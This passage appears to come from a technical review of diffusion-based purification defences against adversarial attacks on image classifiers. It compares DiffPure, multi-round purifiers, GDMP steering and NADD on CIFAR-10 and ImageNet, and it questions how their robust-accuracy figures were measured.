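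Lee and Kim also repeated the sweep over the dose, with five reverse steps for both attacker and defender. Robust accuracy peaked at around t* = 0.2, twice the value that Nie and colleagues had chosen for this limit. The two sweeps differ in the number of reverse steps as well as in the attack, so the stronger attack may not explain the whole shift. But the first table shows the same pattern, with more noise needed against the better-informed attacker.

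They then built a purifier with eight rounds. Four rounds add noise up to t* = 0.03, two up to 0.05 and two up to 0.125, for 470 reverse steps in total. The purifier averages over 10 runs. On CIFAR-10, its natural accuracy was 90.2%. Its robust accuracy under PGD+EOT at 8/255 was 55.8%, nine points above DiffPure.

The two-well example gives a reason to expect such a gain, but the measurement is open to doubt. The most successful attack that Lee and Kim tried used a copy of the defence with only seven reverse steps instead of 470. For DiffPure, attacking through a copy with too few steps raised measured robustness by as much as 16 points, so some of the nine-point gain may come from the same effect.

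Adversarial training still did better on CIFAR-10, with 66.0% accuracy under PGD for a classifier of the same size. Nie and colleagues had reported that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier improves it further. Under Lee and Kim's attack, purification at t* = 0.1 instead lowered one such classifier's accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%.

On ImageNet at 4/255 the ranking was different. DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 38.7%, compared with 42.2% for the eight-round purifier and 39.1% for the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison. Memory and time limited this attack to 20 steps instead of 200, so the ImageNet figures for purification are less reliable than those for CIFAR-10.

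Later estimates for diffusion purifiers range from under 30% (Wang and colleagues) to 55% to 58% (Du and colleagues, 2026), partly because the two groups counted failures differently.

### More noise, with a pull towards the original

If large doses remove attacks but lose the class, a defender might add more noise and steer the restoration back towards the received picture. GDMP, a variant of diffusion purification, steers this way at every reverse step. Lee and Kim tested it against attacks limited to 8/255, measuring closeness by the mean squared difference between pixel values and by SSIM, which compares local structure.

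| Steering | Natural accuracy | BPDA | PGD+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared difference | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Under the stronger attack, each gain in natural accuracy from steering comes with a large loss of robustness, though this loss does not show up under BPDA. It occurs because the input image contains the perturbation and the steering restores it. Confining a Langevin chain to a small ball around its starting image has the same flaw.

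Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, try to avoid this by steering towards a point away from the received picture. They add far more noise than DiffPure does, then choose a target in a random direction from the received picture, at a random distance between a minimum and a maximum. The possible targets therefore form a ring around the picture. The pull towards the target is strongest at the start of the reverse process, weakens as the noise goes down and stops before the end. The reverse steps also add extra noise.

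The ring can't remove the perturbation by itself. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given perturbation, so the target still contains nearly all of the perturbation plus some random displacement. Any removal has to come from the noise and from the final reverse steps, when the pull is off. Nguyen and colleagues say that stopping the pull early helps keep the perturbation from coming back.

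Their theorem gives little reassurance. It guarantees with high probability that the purified picture stays within the maximum distance of the received one, attacked or not. But it guarantees only a small chance that the picture moves at least the minimum distance, about 0.7% for a purifier with 29 steps, and only when that minimum is below 0.007. An attack within 4/255 can move an ImageNet picture by about 6.

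Nguyen and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 44.2% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, 2.07 points above what they give as the previous best. That would put the previous best at 42.16%, almost exactly the ImageNet figure for Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier, which Lee and Kim measured with PGD+EOT. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim found PGD+EOT to be a much stronger attack on purifiers than AutoAttack, with DiffPure's robust accuracy about 17 points lower under PGD+EOT. If the two ImageNet figures do come from different attacks, the two-point gain may not be real.

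The gain in speed is clearer. NADD takes 29 reverse steps and 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture on an H100 graphics card, compared with 47 seconds for the eight-round purifier, which uses 620 steps and eight runs. All of these measurements come from the developers. With so few steps, NADD is also easier for outsiders to attack with direct gradients, the test that lowered the earlier defences' figures.
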